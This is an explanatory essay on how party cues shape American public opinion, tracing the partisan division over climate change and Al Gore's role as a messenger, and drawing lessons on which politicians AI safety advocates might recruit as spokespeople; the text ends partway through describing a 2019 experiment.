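# Partisan messengers, climate change and AI risk: what the division of American climate opinion suggests for AI safety

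## How voters take cues from politicians, and why AI safety advocates worry about it

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes catastrophic harm, including the loss of human control over it. AI safety advocates, who campaign for measures to reduce that risk, want support from both American parties, but the history of climate change gives them reason to doubt that they will keep it. In 1997, Democrats and Republicans held similar views on climate change. Their views later diverged, while Democratic politicians, especially Al Gore, became the issue's best-known advocates. One explanation is that Republicans moved away from the cause because Democrats were its messengers. If so, recruiting mainly Democrats to speak about AI risk could divide opinion on AI in the same way.

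The choice of messenger matters now because the AI safety movement needs new speakers. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, supplied much of the early funding and staff for work on AI risk. As a result, the cause was represented in public mainly by philosophers, programmers and technology donors whom most voters had never heard of. The association with effective altruism became a liability after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors, of fraud. Opponents of AI regulation have since invoked effective altruism to portray worry about AI as the project of a clique. Politicians bring press coverage and voters who already trust them, but many of those willing to speak about AI risk are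 Democrats.

A party cue is a signal that a party or its leaders support or oppose something, which people use to form their own view. For a Republican voter, an endorsement by a Republican senator is an in-party cue and an endorsement by a Democratic senator is an out-party cue. Backlash occurs when people move away from a position because the other side endorsed it. Salience is how much public and media attention an issue receives. A politician who takes up AI risk raises its salience but also sends a party cue, so advocates cannot get the attention a politician brings without linking the issue to that politician's party.

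People rely most on cues when they face issues they find hardest to judge for themselves. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) describes cues as shortcuts that make deciding easier, especially on subjects where the science is far ahead of public understanding. AI risk seems to be one of those subjects.

Partisan sorting happens when views on an issue come to line up with party membership. If Republican leaders dismiss worries about AI, a Republican voter who has those worries may drop them, or may keep them and become a Democrat. Both changes widen the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on the same survey question, but only the first involves a change of mind about AI. Researchers cannot distinguish the two by polling a new sample each year, so they have to follow the same people over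 time.

*What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) describes a study in which Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman tracked a panel of voters while the parties were taking up opposed positions on abortion. Well-informed partisans who cared little about abortion tended to adopt their party's view. Among those who cared a great deal, some changed their view and some changed their party. Less informed voters showed no systematic movement.

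### Zaller's model: receive, accept, sample

John Zaller, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, built the standard account of how cues reach the public in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. The course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* lists its four axioms, which run roughly in the order in which an opinion forms:

1. Reception. The more closely people follow an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand messages about it.
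2. Resistance. People reject arguments that clash with their existing leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash.
3. Accessibility. Considerations that came to mind recently come to mind again more easily.
4. Response. Asked for an opinion, people answer from whatever considerations are in their head at that moment. Most of them have no fixed answer waiting.

The second axiom matters most here. It implies that a voter who does not know that a proposal comes from the other party has no partisan reason to reject it. According to *The RAS Model*, a test of the theory, it follows that politically aware people, who are better at connecting a message with their own values, accept or reject messages more consistently with those values.

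In an example with invented numbers, half of every group of voters initially favours a bill that would require safety tests for AI models. Democratic leaders then argue for it and Republican leaders against it. Attentive voters have an 80% chance of hearing each side's case, and inattentive voters have a 20% chance. Attentive voters accept 75% of what they hear from their own party and 5% of what they hear from the other. Inattentive voters, who often miss where a message comes from, accept 60% from their own party and 40% from the other. The example simplifies Zaller's model by having anyone who accepts a case against their current view switch sides. In the model itself, the case would only add to the considerations they draw on.

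Suppose 100 attentive Democrats start out evenly split on the bill. Of the 50 who oppose it, 40 hear their leaders' case for it and 30 of them accept it. Of the 50 who support it, 40 hear the Republican case against it and 2 of them accept it. Support ends at 50 + 30 − 2 = 78. Among 100 inattentive Democrats, it ends at 50 + 6 − 4 = 52. The effects are reversed for Republicans, so support ends at 22 among the attentive and 48 among the inattentive.

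| Invented example | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before leaders speak | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Leaders divided, attentive voters | 78% | 22% | 56 points |
| Leaders divided, inattentive voters | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| Both parties' leaders in favour, attentive voters | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Both parties' leaders in favour, inattentive voters | 56% | 56% | 0 points |

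The last two rows count only the case each voter hears from their own party. They show a consensus cue, a signal that leaders of both parties agree. Attention still matters in these rows, but it moves voters in both parties in the same direction. The result for divided leaders is awkward for a campaign, because if publicity turns inattentive voters into attentive ones while the leaders disagree, the gap grows from 4 points to 56.

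Zaller's best example of a consensus cue is from 1971, when President Nixon reversed his own policy and imposed wage and price controls, and commentators on all sides applauded. A survey of political activists was already under way. *The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) reports that support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight, while the public as a whole moved about 10 points over the following weeks.

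The Vietnam War was a harder test of the model. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more favourable to the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. Independent reasoning could explain a gap that widens slowly among well-informed people, but it does not easily explain why people with similar values moved in opposite directions at once. The model's explanation is that the loud pro-war message reached both groups, while the faint new antiwar message reached only the people paying most attention.

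More recent surveys fit the pattern too. Zaller examined 2008 data on the best-informed quarter of registered voters. Among them, 63% of those who wanted to leave Iraq also wanted government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. Party explains the link between the two opinions, since nothing about the atmosphere bears on whether to leave Iraq.

### Party label against policy content

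Surveys cannot settle whether people respond to a policy or to its party label, because in ordinary politics they encounter the two together. In *Party Over Policy*, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) separated them by giving students a fabricated newspaper report about a state welfare plan. In one version the plan was more generous than any real American programme, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. In the other it was harsher than any real programme, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans backed the plan; the other half read the reverse.

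On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), liberal students rated the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without. The amount of money the plan gave the poor had no detectable effect on which group liked it. In a second study, of liberals only, students who saw no party labels could tell the plans apart and preferred the generous one, 4.75 to 3.31. Those who saw labels preferred a harsh Democratic plan to a generous Republican one, 5.00 to 3.20. In a third study, of conservatives, students who saw the labels reported reading as closely as those who did not, and remembered about as many details, so laziness does not explain the effect. Students in all these studies denied that their party's position had much influence on their view.

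Cohen had not predicted one of his results. Students in both camps rated a plan higher when its backers seemed unlikely to support it. With Republican backing, the generous plan scored 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. The corresponding effect for Democratic backing was weaker and fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is early evidence that unexpected messengers, speakers whose party or group is assumed to hold the opposite view, have an advantage.

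These were small studies, though. The first had 79 participants, whom Cohen selected for strong partisanship, and nobody had heard of the plan. Cohen expected cues to work best on ambiguous subjects and poorly on settled ones such as abortion. He also gave students both cues at once, their own party's support and the other party's opposition, so the results cannot show which cue had the effect.

For *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Stephen Nicholson asked people during the 2008 presidential campaign about immigration reform and housing foreclosures, two issues on which Barack Obama and John McCain held the same position. Some respondents read only the policy, while others also read that Obama or McCain supported it. According to his summary for the journal's website, AJPS's *Polarizing Cues* (2014), naming McCain did not increase support among Republicans, and naming Obama did not increase it among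 Democrats, but naming either one made the other party's voters more likely to oppose the policy. Another experiment in *Polarizing Cues*, with President George W. Bush as the endorser, had the same result. Party labels alone did not have this effect.

For AI safety advocates, this is the most worrying finding in the literature. Taken literally, it means that a prominent Democrat's support would win them no Democrats and lose them Republicans. Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Elite influence on public attitudes about climate policy* (Van Boven and Sherman, 2021) reviews experiments, including one on climate policy and party cues, in which people's support tracked what they thought their own party wanted more closely than what they thought the other party wanted. That part of the evidence is correlational, and the review calls for experiments that separate the two influences. It also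 reports that when liberal Democrats endorse a climate policy, people infer that conservative Republicans oppose it, even if nobody has told them so. Republicans may therefore react against a Democratic endorsement partly because they assume their own party disagrees. If so, a visible Republican endorsement could correct that assumption.

All these experiments measure people at a single moment. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) looks at voters before and after campaigns, wars and economic shocks. If voters choose politicians by policy, then an issue that suddenly becomes prominent should move them toward the candidate who agrees with them on it. Lenz found that this rarely happened. More often, people had already picked a politician and then adopted that politician's view. This suggests that opinions follow leaders, at least for many voters on many issues, as the messenger account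 of climate change assumes.

### Telling the speaker from the speech

Surveys that show only a politician's name leave out the reasons politicians give, and a voter who changes their mind after a speech may be responding to those reasons. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) designed an experiment to separate the effect of what is said from the effect of who says it. They took one pro-immigrant and one anti-immigrant passage each from recordings of Obama and Donald Trump, and hired an actor to record the same four passages word for word. In October and November 2020, 13,099 Democrats and Republicans each heard one recording or none, and then answered 16 questions about immigration.

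Comparing people who heard the actor with people who heard nothing gives the effect of the words, and comparing them with people who heard the president gives the effect of the speaker. Two further groups heard a president pardoning a Thanksgiving turkey, to check whether the voice alone shifted opinion on immigration, and it did not.

The words of the speeches mattered more than most cue research would suggest. The presidents' speeches moved beliefs by roughly 2 to 8% in the direction of the message, and the shift was statistically significant in seven of eight combinations of speech and party. In nearly all cases, hearing an actor read the same words produced most of the shift. The speaker's identity added to the effect only when a president departed from his party's position and the listeners were his own supporters. Republicans who heard Trump's pro-immigrant passage shifted by 6.9%,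 and 60% of that shift was due to Trump being the speaker. Democrats who heard Obama's anti-immigrant passage shifted by 7.6%, and 44% of that was due to Obama being the speaker.

The model behind the experiment explains why both conditions are needed. Whether a speaker adds anything depends on a product:

surprise × reliability = (1 − P(s|m)) × (P(ω|s,m) − P(ω|not s,m))

Here P(s|m) is the probability a listener would give, before learning the source, that message m came from speaker s. The second bracket is how much more the listener believes a conclusion ω when the message comes from s than when it comes from somebody else. A speaker the listener expected adds almost nothing, because the first bracket is near zero. Backlash occurs when a surprising speaker is distrusted, because the second bracket is then negative and the message pushes listeners away from the conclusion.

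Yet Afrouzi and colleagues found no backlash. Republicans who heard Obama moved toward his position, and Democrats who heard Trump's anti-immigrant passage moved toward Trump's. This is hard to reconcile fully with Nicholson's findings. The most likely reason for the difference is that Nicholson's respondents were given only a name and a one-line policy, whereas these listeners heard an argument, and every passage included an appeal for the two parties to work together. Most people learn a politician's position on AI from a headline, which is closer to Nicholson's setting. Afrouzi and colleagues also measured beliefs minutes after the recording, and they tested two presidents, not the members of Congress whom a campaign is more likely to recruit.

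### Presidents and the Senate

Legislators divide by party when a president champions a bill, even though they do not need a shortcut to find out what is in it. In *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), the political scientist Frances Lee studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found the parties systematically further apart on items from the president's agenda, after controlling for the subject of the issue. Lee's explanation is that a president's success helps the president's whole party, so the other party has a reason to prevent it even when its members do not object to the policy.

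Lee's clearest test used issues on which the parties had no established ideological positions. Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010) reported that 39% of those issues ended in party-line votes in the Senate, rising to 56% when the president had taken a position. Presidents may instead be picking subjects that already divide the parties, a possibility Lee devoted an appendix to in her later book, *Beyond Ideology*. Her finding applies less to a senator who speaks about AI, because far less of the party's fortunes are at stake, than to a president who does so, as Trump has. Once senators split, though, voters start to receive opposed cues, as they do from the divided leaders in Zaller's model.

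### What weakens the theory

Cue effects vary a good deal in size. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* describes research in which party allegiance sometimes dominated people's opinions and sometimes barely mattered. Knowledge about the policy reduced the influence of party, but urging people to think harder did not. The finding about knowledge seems to conflict with Cohen, whose students followed their party whether or not they rated themselves knowledgeable about welfare, and with Zaller, whose best-informed voters were the most partisan. Part of the explanation may be that knowing which party favours a bill is different from knowing what the bill would do.

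Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, found in experiments on oil drilling and immigration that people give more weight to party endorsements and less to arguments when they learn that the parties are far apart. This suggests that a politician's endorsement does less damage on an issue the parties have not yet fought over.

Voters do not necessarily punish politicians who disagree with them. EGAP's *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.* summarizes experiments with politicians' letters to constituents. A letter that merely stated the politician's position made voters more likely to support a policy they had opposed, but the researchers found no evidence that a long justification did the same. This supports the idea that people follow politicians, but it counts against treating backlash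 as their normal response.

Some opinions hardly respond to leaders. Zaller cites data from Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels showing that attitudes to abortion were nearly as stable as party membership over the fifteen years to 1997. Politicians also often avoid trying to change voters' minds because they expect to lose. President Kennedy privately thought the war in Vietnam was hopeless, but he believed voters would remove him from office if he let Vietnam fall to communism.

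Twenty years after his book came out, Zaller thought it had overstated the power of leaders, and two of his reasons bear on AI. The first comes from Lenz, who found that people who adopt their leader's position during a campaign give it little weight when they vote. A partisan gap in the polls may therefore be partly lip service, in which case it would constrain legislators less than it appears to. The second is that Zaller, who had once thought new party positions came from experts, came to believe that activists and interest groups mattered more, because they join a party's coalition and demand that its candidates take their side. Politicians also choose positions by guessing what their voters will want. A Republican senator who dismisses climate change may therefore be reflecting a division that donors, activists or voters had already created, in which case a different Democratic spokesman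 would not have removed it.

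## How American climate opinion divided, and Al Gore's part in it

Global warming became a national issue in the United States in the summer of 1988, during the country's worst drought in fifty years. Congress held hearings on it, and reporters asked whether it had caused the drought. Al Gore, then a Democratic senator from Tennessee, had been raising the subject for years, but Republicans took it up too. George H. W. Bush, who was running for president, promised to answer the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". But in 1989 some members of his administration opposed an international climate treaty, which set off an argument in the press about whether the planet was warming at all (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000, *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*).

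That argument did not yet divide voters by party. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked people how much they worried about six environmental problems, including global warming. In 1990, Democrats, Republicans and independents gave virtually the same answers on all six. By then, members of Congress had long been voting along party lines on environmental bills.

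Guber also combined the six answers into a scale from 0 to 18 and estimated how far a liberal Democrat would differ from a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and gender. The difference was about 1 point in 1990, 2.1 points in 2000 and 4.5 points in 2010. By then the parties were further apart on global warming than on any other national problem Gallup listed, including illegal immigration and health care.

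Democrats became more closely identified with the issue in 1992, when Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate and Bush mocked Gore as "Ozone Man". The following year Clinton proposed a tax on the heat content of fuels. The House of Representatives passed it as part of a budget bill by 219 votes to 213, with no Republican votes, but the Senate dropped the tax after Democrats from energy-producing states objected. Clinton had presented the tax largely as a way to cut the deficit, so voters had little reason to see it as climate policy. Gore was still popular in July 1993, when Gallup found that 55% of Americans viewed him favourably and 30% unfavourably.

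### The 1997 campaign for the Kyoto treaty

The first good measurement of how party cues affected climate opinion comes from the autumn of 1997. Governments were about to meet in Kyoto, Japan, to agree on a treaty limiting greenhouse gases. Clinton and Gore campaigned for it, starting with a televised White House conference on 6 October. Many prominent Republicans replied that the science was doubtful, and business groups paid for advertisements. Television stories on global warming rose from 12 in the three months before October to 224 in the three months after.

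Krosnick and colleagues surveyed 688 adults just before the conference and asked 725 others the same questions after the coverage had died down. National opinion hardly changed overall, but it changed a good deal among people who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans.

| Share agreeing | Strong Democrats, before and after | Strong Republicans, before and after | Partisan gap, before and after |
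|---|---|---|---|
| Warming has been happening | 73% → 87% | 68% → 69% | 5 → 18 points |
| Warming will happen in future | 75% → 77% | 66% → 55% | 9 → 22 points |
| Government should limit air pollution by business | 88% → 94% | 84% → 80% | 4 → 14 points |
| Countries receiving US aid should have to cut pollution | 74% → 84% | 67% → 70% | 7 → 14 points |

The gap widened on all four questions. On whether warming had been happening, nearly all the change came from Democrats moving toward their own leaders, but Republican belief that warming would happen in future fell by 11 points. That fall is the best early evidence of a backlash, although it could equally show Republicans following their own party's sceptics, since they heard from both sides at once. The samples were also small, because strong partisans made up only part of each survey. The researchers interviewed different people the second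 time, so they could not see who had changed their mind.

People who knew little about the subject accounted for most of the change. *American Opinion on Global Warming*, the researchers' summary for a general audience in *Resources*, reports that among strong partisans who said they knew little or nothing, the gap on whether warming had been happening grew from 1 to 20 points. Among those who said they knew at least a moderate amount, it grew only from 9 to 11.

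The campaign did raise the share of Americans who called global warming extremely important to them personally, from 9% to 11%, an increase of more than five million people. Krosnick and colleagues suggest that this may have been the White House's aim, since such people write to their representatives.

The division may not have lasted, or it may never have reached ordinary party supporters. Guber cites a 1998 Gallup poll in which 47% of all Republicans and 46% of all Democrats said the effects of global warming had already begun. A single season of campaigning by a Democratic president and vice president therefore left no visible gap between the parties' supporters on that question.

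### The gap before the film

The lasting division opened in the following decade and was already wide before Gore's film appeared. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) compiles Gallup's results by party from 1997 to 2016. The partisan gap on whether the effects of warming had already begun was 4 points in 1997, 12 in 2001 and 25 in March 2006.

Gore was not in office for most of this time. He lost the 2000 presidential election to George W. Bush, who rejected the Kyoto treaty in 2001 and whose administration later questioned the science. If cues from politicians widened the gap in these years, many of those cues came from Republicans. Between 2001 and 2006, the share of Democrats who said that the effects of warming had begun rose from 61% to 70%, while the Republican share fell from 49% to 45%. The share who said that human activity was the main cause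 of warming stayed at about 70% among Democrats and fell from 53% to 44% among Republicans.

The parties were further apart among college graduates than among people without a degree. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) pooled Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. Among Democrats, 59% of those without a college degree and 79% of those with one said that the effects of warming had begun. Among Republicans, the figures were 40% and 45%. Of the Republicans who said they understood the subject very well, 37% held this view, compared with 44% of other Republicans. The pattern held after McCright and Dunlap controlled for age, gender, race, income and religious attendance.

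Their explanation, which is close to Zaller's, is that educated and attentive people hear more from their own side. This is the reverse of the finding from 1997, when the least informed partisans moved most. One possible reason is that the party positions were new in 1997 and people with no view of their own adopted their party's, whereas ten years later anyone who followed the subject had already learned a party's version of it. The finding does not show that hostility to Democrats was responsible, because, as McCright and Dunlap also point out, limits on emissions conflict with conservative beliefs about free markets, and better-informed conservatives would notice the conflict sooner.

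The pattern has lasted. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree blame human activity for warming, compared with 63% of Democrats who did not study beyond high school. Among Republicans, the share is about one in five at every level of education. Republicans with a postgraduate degree are more likely to blame natural patterns than Republicans who did not study beyond high school (48% compared with 29%).

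### *An Inconvenient Truth* and the Nobel Prize

*An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary built around Gore's slide lecture on global warming, opened in May 2006. It won an Academy Award early in 2007, and that October Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Gallup polls Americans about the environment every March, so it has results from shortly before the film opened, from the following year, and from after the prize.

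McCright and Dunlap note that press coverage of climate change after 2004 far exceeded its earlier peak in 1997. Between March 2006 and March 2007, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 36% to 41%. It rose from 51% to 58% among Democrats and from 19% to 24% among Republicans, whereas a simple backlash would have lowered the Republican figure.

The partisan gap also widened on most questions, but not by much while the film was most prominent. The figures below come from the Gallup results that Dunlap and colleagues assembled.

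| Partisan gap in points | 2001 | March 2006 (before the film) | March 2008 (after the prize) | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of warming have already begun | 12 | 25 | 34 | 41 |
| Human activity is the main cause | 17 | 25 | 32 | 37 |
| News reports exaggerate the problem | 21 | 38 | 42 | 47 |
| Most scientists believe warming is occurring | 10 | 20 | 21 | 30 |
| Warming will be a serious threat in my lifetime | 13 | 22 | 23 | 32 |
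| I worry a great deal about it | 22 | 32 | 29 | 34 |

Averaged over the six questions, the gap grew by about 2.2 points a year from 2001 to 2006, by 1.6 points a year in the two years that included the film and the prize, and by 3.3 points a year from 2008 to 2010. On whether the effects had begun, the gap went from 25 to 24 points in the film's first year, then grew by 10 points in the second. A single jump like that is weak evidence, because each poll covers about 1,000 adults, including only a few hundred supporters of each party, and chance alone can shift the gap on one question by around 10 points.

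Other pollsters found similar results. In July 2006, only a few weeks after the film's release, Pew Research Center (2006) reported that 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saw solid evidence of warming, and that 54% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans blamed human activity. Men and women held almost identical views. The publicity did not obviously increase demand for action. The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that the problem required immediate government action fell from 61% in August 2006 to 55% in January 2007.

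### How Gore's opponents used him

Republicans who watched Fox News, the conservative cable channel, saw a great deal of Gore. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, writing for The Conversation, found that he appeared in 48% of Fox's climate stories in 2006 and 57% in 2007. James Inhofe, the Oklahoma senator who was the leading Republican sceptic, appeared in none of those stories in 2006 and 1% in 2007. Gore appeared much less often in the large newspapers, in 13% of their climate stories in 2006 and 17% in 2007.

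These counts measure only how often Gore featured, not what the stories said about him. The tone was often hostile, at least after he won the Nobel Prize. Big Think's *Only 24% of Republicans Believe Gore Deserves Nobel* describes a Fox discussion in which the columnist Charles Krauthammer reminded viewers that Yasser Arafat had also won the prize, and called the prize the "Kentucky Derby of the left". A guest of another Fox host argued that General David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, should have won it.

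Republican politicians kept up the habit for years. When heavy snowstorms hit Washington in February 2010, Inhofe encouraged his grandchildren to build an igloo on Capitol Hill and named it "Al Gore's new home". Senator Jim DeMint of South Carolina joked on Twitter that the snow would continue until Gore gave in. By making Gore the target, both avoided having to discuss temperature records.

Gore was therefore prominent as a messenger partly because of his opponents. He made the film, but Fox's producers chose to feature him in half their climate stories. They could still have done so even if a dozen Republican senators had campaigned alongside him.

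The clearest measure of how partisans regarded Gore is a Gallup poll from the weekend after the Nobel announcement in October 2007. Gallup asked 1,009 adults whether he deserved the prize, and 43% said yes, 26% said no and the rest had no opinion. Democrats said yes by 62% to 10%, while Republicans said no by 40% to 24%. Gore was fairly popular overall at the time, with a favourable rating of 58%, up from 48% in June 2006.

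The Nobel question measured what people thought of Gore, and Republicans could dislike him without rejecting the idea of climate change. While 24% of Republicans had thought he deserved the prize, 42% said the following March that the effects of warming had already begun.

### Did Gore cause the division?

Researchers disagree about whether Gore's advocacy turned Republicans against climate science. Merkley and Stecula think it probably helped to, because Democratic messages in the news were frequent and clear while Republican ones were few and muddled. They later tested this argument in *Party Cues in the News* (2020), using a time series of coverage and opinion.

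The dispute became heated in 2014, when the Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* defended the charge against Joe Romm, a climate writer at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The institute, which promotes technological answers to environmental problems, pointed out that the partisan gap in the share of people who worried at least "a fair amount" grew from 24 to 35 points between 2006 and 2008. But on the narrower measure of people who worried "a great deal," the gap shrank from 32 to 29 points over the same period.

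The institute also quoted Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies climate opinion at Yale. He said that for every person the film engaged, at least as many rejected it because they already disliked Gore, and that people who dismiss climate change still tend to think of him when the subject comes up. This is the most direct testimony against Gore as a messenger, but it doesn't show that he changed anyone's opinion. Republicans who already doubted the science may have started citing Gore as a reason.

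Several reputable researchers had blamed Gore for partisanship on climate, contrary to the claim by the sociologists Robert Brulle and Aaron McCright that none would. Guber, for one, found it "tempting to suggest" that activists such as Gore had emboldened the opposition. But she also noted that worry about air and water pollution rose and fell together with worry about global warming, so a backlash against Gore cannot account for the whole decline in concern after 2007.

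Gore's film cannot have started the division, because the partisan gap had already reached 25 points on one question and 38 on another before its release in May 2006. The film could have kept the gap growing or prevented it from closing. The polls cannot rule out either possibility, because we cannot observe how opinion would have changed if a Republican had narrated the film.

### The cap-and-trade bill

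Republican belief in climate change fell most after Gore's prominence had peaked. In the 2008 election, John McCain, the Republican nominee, supported a cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit. Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, had filmed an advertisement for climate action with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker. Barack Obama won, and in June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. The Senate never voted on it.

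Between March 2008 and March 2010, the share of Republicans who said the effects of warming had begun dropped from 42% to 29%. By 2010, 72% of Republicans thought the news exaggerated the problem, up from 59%. Dunlap and colleagues connect the change with the reaction against Obama among Republican politicians and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and with organized campaigns by industry and its allies. Frances Lee's work on presidents suggests that Republicans also had cause to stop a climate bill because Obama needed it to pass.

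The recession probably mattered as well. It affected supporters of both parties, and people who fear for their jobs have less attention to spare for the climate. Most of the Republican fall came in the first of those two years, before the House voted, and Democrats fell almost as far that year, from 76% to 68%. The parties moved apart in the second year, when Republicans fell another 3 points and Democrats recovered 2.

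### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

The gap narrowed for a while as Republican belief recovered to 41% in 2016, but it has since grown wider than ever. In March 2026, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, 82% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said that the effects of global warming had already begun, a gap of 54 points, compared with 4 in 1997. Belief has changed more among Democrats since then, rising by 30 points while it fell by 20 among Republicans. Only 6% of Republicans now worry a great deal about global warming, the lowest share Gallup has recorded.

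Gallup found that 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans blame human activity for warming, a gap of 62 points. Pew found a gap of 54 points, with 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans saying so. Pew's figures are lower for both parties partly because it offers more possible answers, including that there is no solid evidence of warming.

Republicans are more sceptical about the cause of global warming than about whether it is happening. Muhlenberg College's national survey in autumn 2025 found that 52% of them saw solid evidence of rising temperatures, not far below the 58% that Pew recorded in 2006 (Muhlenberg College, 2025). Kennedy and Pula (2026) report that 54% of Republicans also want the United States to take part in international efforts on climate change, although only 31% think the federal government is doing too little about it, compared with 87% of Democrats.

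Overall concern about climate change has not declined as opinion has divided by party. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 44% of Americans worried a great deal about global warming, close to the record of 46% in 2020. George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) put the share at least somewhat worried at 66%. An issue can gain supporters while becoming more partisan. This is useful to a movement that needs one party to win elections, but much less useful if its laws have to survive a change of government.

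Younger Republicans are more concerned about climate change than older ones. Kennedy and Pula found that 48% of Republicans under 30 think the government is doing too little about it, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. About four in ten of the younger group blame human activity for warming, compared with 8% of Republicans aged 65 and over. The under-30s were all about ten or younger when *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, so few of them can have formed their views in reaction to Gore. The age gap fits the theory that he put older Republicans off, but it could also exist because young Republicans have spent more of their lives with the evidence of warming and can expect to live with more of its effects.

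## What news coverage and an experiment show about Democratic climate messengers

Polls show when Republicans moved away from climate science, but not whose statements caused the shift. To find that out, researchers have to compare what politicians said in the news with public opinion over time. Merkley and Stecula have made the most direct attempt and conclude that Democratic politicians provoked a backlash among Republicans.

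Their first study, the 2018 paper *Party elites or manufactured doubt?*, looked only at news coverage. It examines the common belief that organized deniers of climate science had filled the news with doubt. *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth*, their summary for general readers in The Conversation, reports that only a small fraction of Republican messages openly denied the science. Politicians became steadily more common in climate stories, but Republican messages stayed muddled until Barack Obama became president. Gore appeared in 16% of the networks' climate stories in 2006 and 23% in 2007, so people who never watched Fox News also saw a lot of him.

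A Republican who followed the news in 2005 would therefore have found the Democratic position on climate change much easier to work out than the Republican one, and might have formed their own view by opposing the Democrats.

### Measuring doubt and party cues

Merkley and Stecula tested that idea in *Party Cues in the News*. Pollsters ask about climate change at irregular intervals and in different words, so no single question gives a usable record. The study therefore combines 172 poll questions into a quarterly index of scepticism from 2001 to 2014. A longer, annual version starts in 1986.

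An index of this kind compares each question only with earlier results from the same question. Suppose the share of people who doubt that warming has begun rises from 30% to 36%, while the share who tell another pollster that the danger is exaggerated rises from 40% to 44%. The first share has grown by a fifth and the second by a tenth, so the index rises by about 15%. It averages the relative changes rather than the percentages themselves because the two polls asked different questions.

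Merkley and Stecula used a computer program to sort articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* by whether they carried messages from Democrats or Republicans, and by which side those messages took. Of the articles with Democratic messages, 97% supported the consensus among climate scientists. Some Republican messages supported it and others attacked it. Since Democrats almost never departed from their position, the data can show what happened when they spoke more or less often, but not how Republicans would have reacted if Democrats had said something different.

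### Did Democratic messages come before Republican doubt?

A Granger test checks whether one series of numbers helps to forecast another. The researcher predicts this quarter's Republican scepticism from its level in earlier quarters, then adds Democratic messages from earlier quarters and checks whether the prediction improves by more than chance would explain.

Democratic messages did improve the forecast of Republican scepticism. The p-value was about 0.03, so an improvement this large would turn up about three times in a hundred if the messages were no help. Republican scepticism did not help to forecast Democratic messages (p = 0.86), so it is unlikely that Democrats were simply speaking up because Republicans had begun to doubt.

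But something else could have prompted Democrats to speak and later made Republicans more sceptical, without one causing the other. For example, a climate bill's sponsors might give speeches straight away, and the companies that would have to pay for it might then campaign against it. Quarterly figures also put a Democratic speech in January and the Republican reply in February into the same period, so they cannot show which of the two a voter was reacting to.

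When the share of Democratic messages in the coverage was ten percentage points higher, Republican scepticism was 0.3 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one quarter's score and the average.) When the share of Republican messages attacking climate science was ten points higher, scepticism was 0.4 standard deviations higher. For the same increase in share, Republican attacks on climate science were therefore linked to Republican scepticism at least as strongly as Democratic messages defending it were.

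The case against the Democratic messengers therefore depends on how common their messages were. In an invented example where Democratic messages rose by 20 points and hostile Republican ones by 5, the Democratic increase would account for 0.6 standard deviations of extra scepticism and the Republican increase for 0.2. If the increases were swapped, the Democratic one would account for 0.15 and the Republican one for 0.8. Republican belief fell most between 2008 and 2010, just as Republican messages were becoming less ambiguous, so the Republican contribution was probably large in those years at least.

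Merkley and Stecula also found that, with party messages held constant, Republicans were less sceptical about climate change when it received more coverage. Coverage alone therefore does not seem to have made Republicans more sceptical, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to draw attention to an issue without a politician's help.

### The 2019 experiment

In 2019 Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment to test whether the cues themselves had an effect. They recruited 2,970 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to six conditions. The control group saw no party cue. Other groups saw a Democratic cue in favour of the climate consensus, a hostile Republican cue, or cues from both parties. Random assignment removes the problem of the climate bill, because on average the groups differ only in the cues they saw.

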